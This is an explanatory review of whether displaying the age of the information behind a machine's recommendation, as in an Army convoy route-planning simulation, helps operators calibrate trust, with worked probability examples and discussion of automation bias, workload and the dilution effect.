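# Showing operators how old the information behind a machine recommendation is: effects on trust, reliance and workload

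## What the age of a recommendation is, and what it means to trust it the right amount

A machine's recommendation is based on information that people or sensors gathered earlier, and the world may have changed since. For example, a program that plans routes for a military convoy might recommend a detour because of a suspected roadside bomb, and note that the report of the bomb is six hours old. The person supervising the convoy, whom researchers call the operator, must accept or reject the detour. The bomb may still be there, or engineers may have removed it four hours ago. Researchers have not settled whether showing the report's age helps the operator decide.

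The case comes from a simulation that Wright, Chen and colleagues ran for the US Army Research Laboratory and reported in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017). Their route-planning program, RoboLeader, sent messages that ended in phrases such as "Potential IED, TOR: 1 [hr]", where IED stands for improvised explosive device and TOR for time of report. Other messages gave four or six hours. The number showed how long ago the program had received the report, so the operator could not tell how long before that somebody had seen the bomb.

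### Four clocks

A time on a screen can refer to at least four different events. Suppose a patrol notices wires beside a road at 06:00. The patrol is out of radio range, so its report reaches the machine only at 08:00. At 13:40 a convoy comes near the spot and the machine computes a detour. The screen last refreshed at 13:59, and the operator reads it at 14:00.

| Event | Clock time | Age at 14:00 | What the operator can learn from it |
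|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol observes the wires | 06:00 | 8 hours | How long the situation has had to change |
| Machine receives the report | 08:00 | 6 hours | How long the machine has held the report |
| Machine computes the detour | 13:40 | 20 minutes | Which later reports the advice leaves out |
| Screen refreshes | 13:59 | 1 minute | Whether the display is still live |

Only the eight-hour figure is the age of the information, although all four ages are true and a designer could print any of them beside the word "updated". The other three can only understate it, because a machine cannot receive a report before someone makes the observation, or compute a detour from a report it does not yet have. The age of the information is the time since the machine received the report plus the delay before it arrived. An operator who reads "TOR: 6" sees only the time since the report arrived and has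 to guess the delay, which here is two hours. A report that passes through several headquarters might take a day, and if a second unit passes on the same old sighting, the time of report resets to zero even though nobody has looked at the road again.

The two later times, computation and refresh, don't indicate whether the bomb is still there, but they are useful in other ways. If an all-clear arrives at 13:50, an operator can tell from the computation time that the detour doesn't take it into account. The refresh time helps an operator spot a frozen screen.

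Age is also different from staleness. Information is stale when it is old enough that it may no longer be true, and how old that is depends on how fast the situation changes. Suppose hazards of a given kind disappear at a steady rate, so that half are gone after a period *h*. The chance that one is still there after a time *t* is then 2^(−t/h). If *h* is two hours for fog and 24 hours for roadside bombs (both figures are invented), then after eight hours the fog has a 6% chance of still being there and the bomb a 79% chance. An operator who confused the time of report with the time of observation, and so took eight hours for six, would double the estimate for the fog, to 12.5%, but raise the estimate for the bomb only to 84%.

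### Trust, reliance and calibration

Research on automation distinguishes trusting a machine from following its advice. In *Trust in automation*, a widely used review, Lee and See (2004) define trust as an attitude, specifically the expectation that the machine will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is what the person then does, which also depends on their intentions and circumstances. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or judge that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. Workload and self-confidence affect behaviour too, so Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it.

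Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See give examples of too much trust and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* kept relying on a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

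For a single recommendation, the possibilities fit in a table of two rows and two columns. In the convoy case they look like this:

| | Advice right: the hazard is still there | Advice wrong: the road is clear |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator accepts** | Correct acceptance: the convoy avoids the hazard | Incorrect acceptance: the convoy makes a needless detour |
| **Operator rejects** | Incorrect rejection: the convoy drives towards the hazard | Correct rejection: the convoy keeps to a safe road |

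If nothing else changes, more trust moves decisions from the lower row to the upper one in both columns, so there are fewer incorrect rejections but more incorrect acceptances. Suppose a machine makes 18 recommendations and 12 are right, the proportion Wright and colleagues used. An operator who trusts the machine completely accepts all 18 and makes six mistakes, while one who doesn't trust it at all rejects all 18 and makes 12. Complete trust leads to fewer mistakes, but neither operator is telling good advice from bad, which an age cue (anything on a display that conveys age) is meant to help them do.

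A fall in incorrect acceptances is not enough to prove that a cue works, because the operator may also be rejecting more of the right recommendations. An experimenter has to count both kinds of error. Suppose that, without the cue, an operator accepts 10 of 12 right recommendations and 4 of 6 wrong ones. Counting the 2 wrong ones rejected, that makes 12 good decisions. With the cue, the operator becomes warier and accepts 8 of the right ones and 2 of the wrong ones. Incorrect acceptances have halved, but the number of good decisions is still 12. If the operator had still accepted 10 of the right ones and only 2 of the wrong ones, there would have been 14 good decisions, and the cue would have helped.

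The two errors may also differ in how much harm they do. Wright and colleagues told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original road, so an incorrect acceptance wastes some time, while an incorrect rejection may put the convoy beside a bomb. The experimenters scored the two errors equally, which is reasonable for measuring judgement, but a commander would not treat them as equal. In this case, an age cue that made operators warier of every recommendation could do harm even if the number of good decisions stayed the same. The same wariness could save lives where acting on old information is the dangerous choice.

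Many studies measure trust with a questionnaire, but a high score doesn't show that trust is well calibrated, because calibration also depends on how reliable the machine is. The convoy participants rated twelve statements, such as "I can trust the RoboLeader system", from 1 to 7, for a total between 12 and 84. Two participants could each score 60 even if one accepted every recommendation and the other accepted only the right ones. Nor can a score of 60 out of 84 be compared directly with the two-thirds of cases in which the machine was right. In one convoy experiment, three groups saw different displays, and the group with the fewest incorrect acceptances also had the lowest average trust score, so a designer who went by the questionnaire would have ranked that group's display last.

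The timing of the questionnaire is also a problem, because participants filled it in once, after three missions, whereas the age of the information changed from one recommendation to the next. An age cue should improve what Lee and See call "temporal specificity", the degree to which trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what a machine can do. An operator whose trust has this quality will believe a ten-minute-old report of fog and doubt an eight-hour-old one, but may well describe their overall trust in the machine as moderate.

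### Supervising several things at once

Operators rarely have only the recommendation to think about. In supervisory work, one person oversees several automated processes, steps in where needed and has limited time for each. In the convoy simulation, each participant was likewise responsible for a crewed vehicle, a ground robot and a drone, and had to watch camera views for threats, read messages from a commander and answer the commander's questions. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds. Six times in each half-hour mission, RoboLeader proposed a change of route. The participant had 15 seconds to acknowledge the proposal, after which the simulation paused until they had decided. Few operators outside a laboratory get such a pause, so additional information was probably easier to use in the simulation than it would be in the field.

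Workload is the mental demand and time pressure that such a job puts on a person. Researchers often measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that Hart and Staveland published in 1988. Its six scales cover mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well the person thinks they did. The convoy experiments used the weighted form, in which the person rates each scale and then chooses, from each of the fifteen possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average of the ratings.

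Suppose an operator gives these ratings out of 100, with the weight in brackets: mental demand 80 (5), time pressure 60 (4), effort 70 (3), performance 40 (2), frustration 30 (1) and physical demand 10 (0). The products add up to 960, and dividing by 15 gives a score of 64. A low number on the performance scale means the operator was satisfied.

A score of this kind covers a whole session. If reading "TOR: 6" takes a second or two, six times in half an hour, the score could easily miss that effort amid the work of watching the camera views and answering the commander's questions. Wright and colleagues therefore also recorded eye movements and pupil size, and counted how many threats the participants spotted in the camera views. The eye measures can be ambiguous, because pupils widen under mental load but also respond to light, and a long fixed gaze can mean either hard thinking or daydreaming.

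Busy operators have a reason to follow a machine's advice without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a recent conference paper, describes it as deferring to a system even when contradictory evidence is available. Participants in the convoy simulation had such evidence, because the map and the commander's messages gave them enough information to choose the right route without RoboLeader. Wright and colleagues could therefore use incorrect acceptances to measure automation bias. This measure is imperfect, since a participant who checked carefully but misread a message makes the same error as one who never checked. The researchers tried to distinguish the two by timing each decision, assuming that a quick acceptance involved less thought.

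### Where age belongs in an explanation

One common remedy for automation bias is transparency, which means designing the display so that the operator can understand what the machine intends, why, and with what expected result. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out a three-level model of transparency called the SAT model. Level 1 covers the machine's current actions and plans, Level 2 its reasoning, and Level 3 its projection of what will happen, including how likely the plan is to succeed and how uncertain the machine is. For the convoy, Level 1 is the detour, Level 2 is the suspected bomb, and Level 3 might be an arrival twenty minutes late with a stated chance of meeting no threat. The levels follow the engineer Mica Endsley's earlier account of how people understand a changing situation, in which a person perceives what is there, grasps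 what it means and then projects what comes next.

Age is relevant to all three levels. Wright and colleagues treated it as additional reasoning, which belongs to Level 2: some participants saw the reason for a detour, and others saw the reason and the time of report. But the age of an observation is also part of the present situation (Level 1), since "a bomb on the road" and "a bomb on the road eight hours ago" are different descriptions. It affects Level 3 too, because old information makes any projection less certain. The convoy messages included no confidence rating, and the researchers added the time to encourage operators to weigh the quality of the information for themselves. Operators who saw that a report was six hours old therefore had to judge whether the hazard was probably still there, without a half-life like the one used in the calculation above.

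There are three views of how a designer should handle the age of a recommendation. One is to show the age, so that the operator can discount old advice. Another is to leave a bare time off the display, because a number without a meaning adds doubt but no guidance. The third is that the machine should act on age itself, by checking again, lowering its stated confidence or withdrawing the advice. The disagreement is about whether a bare time helps operators or confuses them, whether they notice an age cue and read it correctly, how much attention the cue takes, and whether the machine or the operator can better judge how fast the situation is changing.

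## The case for showing the age

An operator can learn little about a particular recommendation from the machine's general record. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, surveyed research on what people need to know before they accept or reject a machine's advice. They give the example of a program that was right 99% of the time in testing. That figure doesn't help anyone recognise the 1% of cases where the program is wrong. To tell good advice from bad, an operator has to see something that differs between the two. Where conditions change quickly, that may be the age of the information behind the advice.

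Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation, which they treat as distinct from calibration. If a machine is right half the time, an operator who gives every recommendation an even chance of being right is correct on average but has no resolution. In their account, trust rests on three kinds of information: the machine's performance (what it does and how well it has done it), its process (how it works and whether that suits the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). Age seems to belong mainly to process, because it affects whether a method suits the situation. For example, routing a convoy around reported bombs is sensible while the reports are fresh, but not once most of the bombs have gone. Applying their account to age is an inference, since Lee and See write about automation in general.

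Without a displayed age, operators would have to learn from experience when to doubt the machine, which is slow. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault affected trust most at once and then less and less for some time, and trust took time to recover. Trust that adjusts this slowly can't keep up with an age that changes from one recommendation to the next. Trust also tends to follow a machine's worst behaviour, so an operator who once made a needless detour because of an old report may doubt the next fresh one too. If the screen had shown that the old report was six hours old, the operator could have blamed its age and gone on trusting fresh reports. Similarly, Lee and See report that when a fault persists, trust falls only until operators understand it and learn to allow for it. These findings come from people supervising automatic controllers, for example in a simulated pasteurisation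 plant, and the faults did not involve old information.

A machine can also report the age of its information when it can't detect that its recommendation is wrong. Cancro and colleagues think calibrating trust is so hard because the machine has to warn its supervisor about a bad recommendation that it has assessed as good. A route planner can't detect whether engineers have visited a road since the last report, but it can calculate how old the sighting is if somebody recorded when it took place.

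### The argument as a calculation

The half-life from the previous section makes the argument exact. Assume that every report is true when somebody makes the observation, and that a recommendation is right for as long as the report behind it stays true. If *h* is the half-life, a recommendation based on information of age *a* is right with probability

q(a) = 2^(−a/h).

An operator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should accept advice when q(a) is above one half and reject it otherwise. This means accepting advice only when the information behind it is younger than one half-life (*a* < *h*).

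The convoy messages gave times of 1, 4 and 6 hours. This example assumes that these are true ages, that they are equally common, and that the two kinds of error are equally bad. The table shows the results for two invented half-lives.

| Age of the information | Chance the advice is right, half-life 3 hours | Best decision | Chance the advice is right, half-life 48 hours | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
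| 1 hour | 0.79 | Accept | 0.99 | Accept |
| 4 hours | 0.40 | Reject | 0.94 | Accept |
| 6 hours | 0.25 | Reject | 0.92 | Accept |
| **Good decisions when the operator sees the age** | 72% | | 95% | |
| **Good decisions when the operator does not** | 52% | | 95% | |

If the half-life is three hours, an operator who sees the age accepts the one-hour advice and is right 79% of the time. The operator rejects the four-hour and six-hour advice, and is right 60% and 75% of the time, respectively. The average is 72%. An operator who can't see the age does best by rejecting all the advice, since it is right only 48% of the time overall. That operator is right 52% of the time, so in this case showing the age raises the share of correct decisions by about 20 percentage points.

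With a half-life of 48 hours, even the oldest advice is very probably right, so both operators accept everything and the age changes no decision. The display would be equally useless with a half-life of 30 minutes, because even the one-hour advice would be right only a quarter of the time and both operators should reject everything. For these three ages, the display can improve decisions only when the half-life is between one and six hours.

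The same reasoning gives a general formula. An operator who sees the age and uses it properly makes good decisions at a rate equal to the average, over all the ages that occur, of the larger of q(a) and 1 − q(a). Without the age, the rate is the larger of the average q(a) and one minus that average. Seeing the age can never lower this operator's rate, but it raises the rate only if some recommendations fall on each side of the cut-off.

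### What has to be true for the age to help

An age label is therefore useful only if the ages vary. If every report reached the screen four hours after the observation, an instructor could teach operators once whether to believe four-hour-old reports, and a label reading "4 hours" would add nothing. The information must also go out of date over a period comparable to the ages shown.

The operator must also know roughly how fast the situation changes. How accurate that estimate needs to be depends on the ages of the information. If the true half-life is three hours, an operator who believes it is between one and four hours will make the same decisions as one who knows the exact figure and be right 72% of the time. An operator who believes it is five hours will also accept advice based on four-hour-old information and be right 65% of the time. An operator who believes it is 12 hours will accept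 all the advice and be right 48% of the time, slightly less often than one who never saw the age.

The opposite mistake can do much more damage. Suppose the half-life is 48 hours but the operator thinks it is three hours. This operator rejects the four-hour and six-hour advice, nearly all of which is sound, and makes good decisions 37% of the time instead of 95%. Showing an age without guidance therefore makes most sense where operators know their hazards well. For example, an experienced road crew is more likely than a new arrival to know how long fog lasts in a particular valley.

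The cut-off also depends on how much harm each error does. If an incorrect rejection does *k* times as much harm as an incorrect acceptance, the operator should accept whenever q(a) is above 1/(1 + k), which means up to an age of h × log₂(1 + k). If the two errors are equally harmful, this is one half-life, as before. If driving towards a bomb is nine times as bad as making a needless detour, the cut-off rises to about 3.3 half-lives, or about ten hours for a half-life of three hours. All three ages fall below that, so the operator should accept every detour and the age makes no difference to the decision.

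Now suppose that the machine recommends a road because a patrol found it clear, and that acting on an out-of-date report is three times as bad as ignoring a good one. The cut-off falls to about 1.2 hours. An operator who sees the age can use the one-hour report, while one who doesn't should refuse all three. Showing the age therefore helps more with advice of this kind than with warnings that do little harm if followed in error.

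The model assumes, perhaps wrongly, that every report is true when made and that hazards disappear at a steady rate. If only 80% of reports were true when made, the cut-off for equal costs and a half-life of three hours would fall from three hours to two. Fog often lifts after sunrise, so a report from 04:00 may still be good at 06:00 but worthless at 10:00. An operator who knows this can allow for it, but would find the clock time of the report more useful than its age in hours.

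### When the operator knows something newer

So far the operator has known only what the machine reported about the road. In practice, operators also hear from other people, and some of what they hear never reaches the machine. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), which extends the SAT model of transparency, describes a hypothetical case. A machine reports that its plan takes three constraints into account. The operator knows that one constraint is unimportant, based on the mission's requirements and on intelligence reports that the machine can't read. The operator therefore tells the machine to ignore that constraint. If the machine had given only its plan, the operator might not have realised that a better one was possible.

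An operator can make that kind of correction from a reason alone, but knowing the information's age also lets the operator tell which of two conflicting reports is newer. Suppose a machine proposes a detour around a bomb, but the operator has heard on the radio that engineers cleared the road two hours ago. If the machine's information is six hours old, the engineers have probably dealt with that bomb and the detour is unnecessary. If it is one hour old, somebody has seen a bomb since the road was cleared, and the operator should accept the detour.

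Age can be useful in this situation even when the hazard changes slowly. Suppose the half-life is 48 hours, for which the age was no help in the table, and the information is again 1, 4 or 6 hours old with equal frequency. If the engineers missed nothing, an operator who sees the age will be right almost every time. One who doesn't can do no better than reject every detour, which is right two times in three. The operator only has to compare two times and doesn't need to know the half-life. This is probably the best argument for showing age to a person, because it holds even if operators don't know how fast things change. It applies only to news that reaches the operator alone, since a machine that also received the engineers' report could make the comparison itself.

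The operator can get this comparison wrong if the screen counts age from the time of report. Suppose engineers cleared the road at 07:00, between the patrol's sighting at 06:00 and its arrival at the machine at 08:00. At 14:00 the screen reads "6 hours", so the operator thinks the sighting came an hour after the clearance and accepts a detour around a bomb that is no longer there. The true age, eight hours, would have shown that the road was cleared after the sighting.

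### Experiments on what the operator knows

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, tested whether people judge a machine's advice better when they know the situation behind it. They were interested in shared situation awareness, in which the person and the machine have the same understanding of the facts that matter to the decision. Participants recruited online played a commander in orbit around Mars who had to decide whether to land a probe. One group first looked at three screens of context, covering navigation satellite positions, dust storms and the craft's angle of entry into the atmosphere. Another group looked at the same screens and answered a question about each. A control group saw no context.

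All participants then studied six charts of a proposed trajectory and made a provisional decision to land or abort. They saw the recommendation from the program, called the AI Mission Computer, only after making this decision, and they could then change it. Each person made ten decisions without a time limit. The program was always right for 90 participants. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed under particular weather conditions that the researchers did not reveal.

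When the program was always right, participants with context chose the answer it went on to recommend 80–95% of the time, compared with 60–85% for those without context. After seeing the recommendation, both groups agreed with it about 90% of the time on average, with no noticeable difference between them, so the reliable recommendations made up for what the control group didn't know.

The context mattered more when the program could be wrong. Participants who had it were less likely to agree with a wrong recommendation, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), but their agreement with wrong advice still fell only towards 40%. Their agreement with right advice drifted upwards, which would be expected if the context helped them tell right advice from wrong rather than making them warier of all advice.

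Srivastava and colleagues state in their abstract that the technique calibrated trust accurately, but participants' questionnaire ratings of trust in the program's capabilities did not differ significantly with the amount of context (p = 0.48). Their reliance on the program did improve. *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, which appears to be the journal version of the same study, also reports that participants could tell when to rely on the program.

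The result indirectly supports the case for showing age. The weather indicated when the program would fail, and only participants with the context screens could see it. They seem to have used the weather to tell good advice from bad, as an operator would have to use age. But the researchers deliberately matched the context to the information that the program used, so no participant had newer information than the program. The experiment therefore doesn't test the example of the engineers on the radio.

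The study also does not show whether the order of presentation matters, although the researchers describe their technique as a way of ordering information. Everyone who received context saw it before the recommendation, and the control group received none, so the benefit could come from having the context rather than from seeing it first. Participants also committed to a decision before they saw the advice. A convoy operator who reads a proposed detour and the age of the information behind it in the same message has no chance to decide first.

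Experiments on the SAT model come closer to that situation, because the machine presents its advice and the supporting information together. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* summarises a study by Mercado and colleagues (2016), in which students decided whether to accept a program's plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. Some saw basic information about the plan, some also saw the program's reasoning, and some saw its projections and uncertainty as well. The students were best at accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones when they saw all this information. Stowers and colleagues later separated uncertainty from the other projections and again found that participants performed best with the fullest display.

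In a third experiment, however, people worked alongside a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Showing projections improved their understanding of the robot, but adding its uncertainty did not help further. None of the three experiments tested age separately from other information, so they support transparency in general more than an age cue in particular.

### What surveys of trust calibration cover

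Two surveys give a wider view of the information that researchers have added to machine advice. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 experiments that compared people's trust with what the system could actually do. They group the methods by when the operator receives help:

- before using the system, people may get training or information about its abilities, reliability and known malfunctions
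- during use, they may see alarms, confidence ratings, displays of uncertainty or explanations
- afterwards, they may get feedback on their own performance or the system's

Age does not appear by name in this list. Cancro and colleagues sort the content of such information into seven kinds, and age is not one of those either:

| Kind of information | What the operator learns |
|---|---|
| Case-based | How the machine handled similar cases |
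| Sensitivity | How far an input would have to change to alter the advice |
| Influence | Which inputs counted most |
| Confidence or risk | How likely the machine thinks it is to be right, or an event to occur |
| Historic performance | How often it has succeeded in comparable situations |
| Uncertainty | How much it doesn't know about the outcome |
| Logic rationale | The reasoning that led to the advice |

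Age could fit under several of these headings, depending on how a designer presents it. The message "This report is six hours old" describes an input and hints at uncertainty. The message "Reports of this age have been right 25% of the time" describes historic performance, and the operator would not need to know the half-life to use it.

These lists do not show that researchers have neglected age. Wischnewski and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers from journals and conferences, which ruled out technical reports such as the Army's account of the convoy experiments. Their broader categories, such as cues or uncertainty displays, could also include studies of age. Cancro and colleagues started with a few keyword searches, followed the references, and considered only information that passes from one machine to one person. Neither group looked for research on displays that show old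 information without recommending anything, such as cockpit weather displays.

The surveys are more useful on related cues. Wischnewski and colleagues found that confidence ratings, uncertainty information and updates on reliability helped people calibrate their trust in several experiments, while explanations had mixed results. They also warn that many studies measured calibration poorly. These studies usually checked whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one, which can't show whether they trusted either the right amount. Only 18 of the 96 papers compared what people did with what they ideally should have done.

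Of the studies in both surveys, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) is the most relevant to age. Participants calibrated their trust better when a decision aid continually updated its confidence than when it gave one fixed figure for its reliability. Cancro and colleagues explain that "confidence" in that study meant how closely the current case matched the system's training data. Like age, it could change from one case to the next, so the result supports giving operators information about the case at hand. But operators can see from a confidence figure which cases to doubt and how strongly, whereas they have to work that out themselves if they are shown only the age.

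## The case against showing a bare time

Wright and colleagues meant the time of report to make operators more careful, but in an experiment with 60 participants, those who saw it with the reason for a detour accepted more wrong detours than those who saw only the reason. A third group saw neither. The researchers thought the time, which came with no confidence rating, "appeared to create ambiguity for the participant", who then deferred to the machine. They advise designers to be careful about how much of a machine's reasoning to show, and which parts.

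This objection applies mainly to a bare time, such as "TOR: 6 [hr]", which gives the operator a number but no rule for interpreting it. The objection is much weaker against a message such as "six hours old; fog reports usually hold for two", a symbol that fades, or a warning that a report has expired.

A bare time could lead operators to accept wrong advice in at least four ways. They may be unsure what the time means and defer to the machine (ambiguity), or they may have too much to process (overload). Wright and colleagues write about both. Operators may also give less weight to better evidence, an effect that psychologists call dilution and that comes from experiments on human judgement in general. Finally, they may take a precise figure as a sign that the advice is well founded (reassurance), though this is a conjecture.

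| Mechanism | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Other signs to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | More | Less | The effect disappears when operators learn how to read the number |
| Overload | More, if operators fall back on the machine | Could go either way | Slower decisions, higher workload, worse performance on a second task |
| Dilution | More | More | The effect appears where age has no bearing on the decision |
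| Reassurance | More | Less | Higher trust ratings, and old reports reassure as much as fresh ones |

Every mechanism would lead to more incorrect acceptances, so the convoy result doesn't distinguish between them. Incorrect rejections would be more informative, but they hardly differed between the groups. Participants rejected only about one in twelve correct recommendations, so that rate could not have fallen much.

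### Ambiguity and deferral

An operator who reads "six hours" needs to know when the clock started, how fast the hazard changes and whether the program has already allowed for the age of the information, but the message includes none of this. An operator who discounts old reports that the program has already discounted will be too sceptical, and one who leaves the discounting to a program that hasn't done it will be too trusting.

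Deferring to the machine may then look sensible. Suppose an operator who reads the map and the commander's messages can pick the right route 90% of the time. Over 18 recommendations, that makes about 16 good decisions, while accepting everything from a program that is right two times in three makes 12. Now suppose the puzzling number shakes the operator's confidence, and they think they are right only 60% of the time. The program now seems more reliable than their own reading, which is as good as before, and by following it they lose about four good decisions. (The 90% and 60% are invented.) A reminder to stay alert wouldn't help this operator much, because they haven't stopped thinking.

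In the convoy task, accepting the machine's recommendation was also the safer choice for anyone in doubt, because participants knew that the detour was at least as safe as the original road. If a machine instead recommended driving down a road that a patrol had found clear, an unsure operator might well refuse. Ambiguity may therefore push people towards whichever choice seems safer, whether or not the machine recommends it.

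One failed prediction counts against ambiguity as the explanation. The researchers expected the ambiguous time to make participants worse at judging what would happen to the convoy next, but scores on those questions rose across the three groups and were highest among participants who saw the time.

If ambiguity is the problem, the obvious remedy is to explain the number. The message could state that the age is counted from the sighting, that the program has not taken it into account, and that such reports usually stay valid for a day. This would fit Wright and colleagues' suggestion that giving operators more information about their surroundings may reduce the harm.

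### Overload, and a changing explanation

Wright and colleagues expected the time to overload participants. They predicted that performance would improve when participants saw a reason and decline when they saw the time as well. They also expected participants who saw the time to take longer to decide, report a higher workload and spot fewer threats in the camera views. Most of these effects did not appear. The overall workload score fell slightly, and the number of threats spotted did not differ significantly. On the separate workload scales, participants who saw the time reported more effort but less time pressure.

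The researchers discussed the result in four publications, which appear to describe the same 60 participants and so should not count as four confirmations. *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) suggests both that the added detail began to overwhelm participants and that it created ambiguity, which encouraged them to defer. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload*, from the same year, emphasises ambiguity and attributes both the extra effort and the complacent behaviour to it.

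The full Army report of June 2017 adds that participants who saw the time may have been "out of the loop", meaning too detached from the task to supervise it properly. As evidence, it notes that they felt less time pressure than the group with only a reason, and that their gaze rested for slightly shorter periods. It concludes that their automation bias had "more complex reasons than simply higher workload". Later that year, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Complacent Behavior*, analysed which parts of the screen participants looked at, as another way to tell careless acceptances from honest misreadings. They concluded that participants who saw no reason were probably complacent, whereas those who saw the time were more likely overwhelmed by "the amount and/or type of information".

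These explanations are hard to reconcile, because an overwhelmed operator is trying to use the information and failing, while a detached one isn't trying to use it. The higher effort ratings fit an overwhelmed operator better. But the time added only one short item to each message, so operators probably had more trouble with what it meant than with the extra length, and "type of information" may refer to that ambiguity.

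The right design depends on which of these problems operators have. A detached operator needs a reason to look at the evidence, an overwhelmed one needs less to process, and a puzzled one needs an explanation of the number. Explaining how to read the age takes up space and time, so it could make things worse if the problem is overload. A fading symbol would avoid the extra text, if operators learn beforehand what the fading means.

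### Dilution

People often make weaker judgements when they receive useless information along with useful information. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley published a well-known set of experiments on this in 1981. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, describe one in which people predicted a student's grades. When they knew only that the student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, they made confident predictions. When they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved towards the middle, sometimes dramatically. Nisbett and his colleagues thought that people were judging by resemblance. A student who studies three hours a week resembles the popular picture of someone with poor grades, but less so if the student also keeps plants.

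In an experiment by Shanteau (1975), people's estimates can be compared with the correct answer. Box A held 70% white beads and 30% red, and box B held the reverse. An experimenter drew beads from one box, returning each before drawing the next, and participants estimated the chance that the box was A. If the boxes are equally likely at the start, each white bead multiplies the odds on box A by 7/3 and each red bead by 3/7, so one white and one red bead cancel out.

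| Beads drawn so far | Average estimate for box A | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 white | 69.3% | 84.5% |
| 3 white, 1 red | 64.0% | 84.5% |
| 4 white, 2 red | 60.6% | 84.5% |

The last four beads carried no information about the box, yet the average estimate fell by almost nine percentage points.

In the convoy experiment, the strong evidence was the commander's message about whether a hazard was still there. If an irrelevant time diluted the effect of that message, participants would accept more wrong detours and fewer right ones. The experiment showed only an increase in wrong detours accepted, which fits dilution poorly.

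Dilution also occurs only when the extra information is useless, and knowing a report's age is often useful. In the earlier calculation, the age was valuable when the half-life was three hours but useless when it was 48 hours, so it could dilute better evidence only in the second case. Dilution is therefore a reason to leave the time off reports of hazards that change slowly, or to show it with a note that the age makes no difference.

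According to *The Moral Dilution Effect*, researchers have found dilution in product evaluations and probability judgements as well as predictions about people, but they disagree about its cause. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces part of it to the ordinary assumption that people mention things because they matter. In an experiment with product information, the effect did not appear when participants had reason to question that assumption. An operator could easily make the same assumption about a time in a hazard warning, since a designer chose to put it there. An instructor might prevent this by explaining that the time is only for the records.

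Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant details weaken a prediction about a person when they make that person seem less typical of a category, and can strengthen it when they make the person seem more typical. If this applies to warnings, a recent time might make a bomb report more convincing and an old time might make it less so, which is roughly how a careful operator should treat those times. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* also challenges the usual view that people combine the evidence badly.

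Layout may matter too. Hotaling, Cohen and colleagues (2015), in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, found more dilution when they separated the top and bottom halves of a face. This might be a reason to put the age in the same phrase as the hazard rather than in a separate field, although reading a message is very different from judging a face.

### Reassurance

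A time of report may also make advice look better founded than it is. "Potential IED" sounds like a guess, while "Potential IED, TOR: 6 [hr]" sounds like a log entry. The time shows that the program received a report, but not that anyone has checked the road since. Operators who take the time as a mark of quality will accept more advice whatever the number is, while those who read it as an age will accept less as the number rises. An experimenter could therefore test which reading operators make by comparing how often they accept advice based on one-hour-old and six-hour-old reports when both are equally likely to be right.

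The trust questionnaire offers some support. Wright and colleagues predicted that adding the time would lower trust, but participants who saw it reported more trust than those who saw only the reason. If the ambiguity had made them doubt the machine, they would more likely have reported less. However, participants who saw no reason at all also reported fairly high trust. The researchers suggest that seeing only the reason made people more critical of the program, which would mean that the result to explain is the low rating in that group.

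A cue that expresses doubt, such as "This report has expired", is less likely to reassure operators. But a symbol that fades with age starts out bright, and an operator may think the brightness means the report is true when it only means the report is new.

### Responsibility without the means to judge

A time stamp can also change who gets the blame. Suppose a machine recommends a road because a patrol found it clear six hours ago. The screen shows the time, the operator accepts, and the convoy hits a bomb planted after the patrol. An investigator can then point out that the operator knew how old the report was, so the operator seems at fault rather than the designer. But nobody told the operator how long a clear road stays clear, and the operator may have had no way to get a newer report. Participants in the convoy simulation, for example, could only accept or reject a proposal.

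A defender of the time stamp might reply that people who must answer for a decision will study the evidence more carefully. Tetlock and Boettger tested how much this care helps. They gave 160 students descriptions like those in the grade experiments, and some expected to have to justify their predictions. The descriptions included irrelevant details, such as how often the described student played tennis and whether he was cheerful. At least 80% of a separate group had judged each of these details worthless for the prediction. The experimenters also told participants that they did not have to use the information.

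Participants who expected to justify themselves diluted their predictions more than the others did. They seem to have used more of all the information they had, without getting better at telling which of it was useful. Avoiding extreme answers that would be hard to defend wouldn't explain why they also responded more strongly to additional useful evidence.

If operators behave as the students did, fear of blame will make them give more weight to the time of a report, whether or not it matters. This would help where hazards change quickly and the operator knows how quickly, but do harm where the report's age is irrelevant. The students were predicting grades and, in a second task, whether a man was likely to be a child abuser. Both tasks are very different from supervising a machine, so the finding may not apply to operators.

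If the time were removed from the screen, the operator would still have to answer for the decision but would know less when making it. It would be fairer to give the operator a rule and an action to take. For example, the screen might read, "Six hours old. Limit for this road: four hours. Request a new report." Whoever set the four-hour limit would then share responsibility if it was wrong.

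## The case for letting the machine act on age itself

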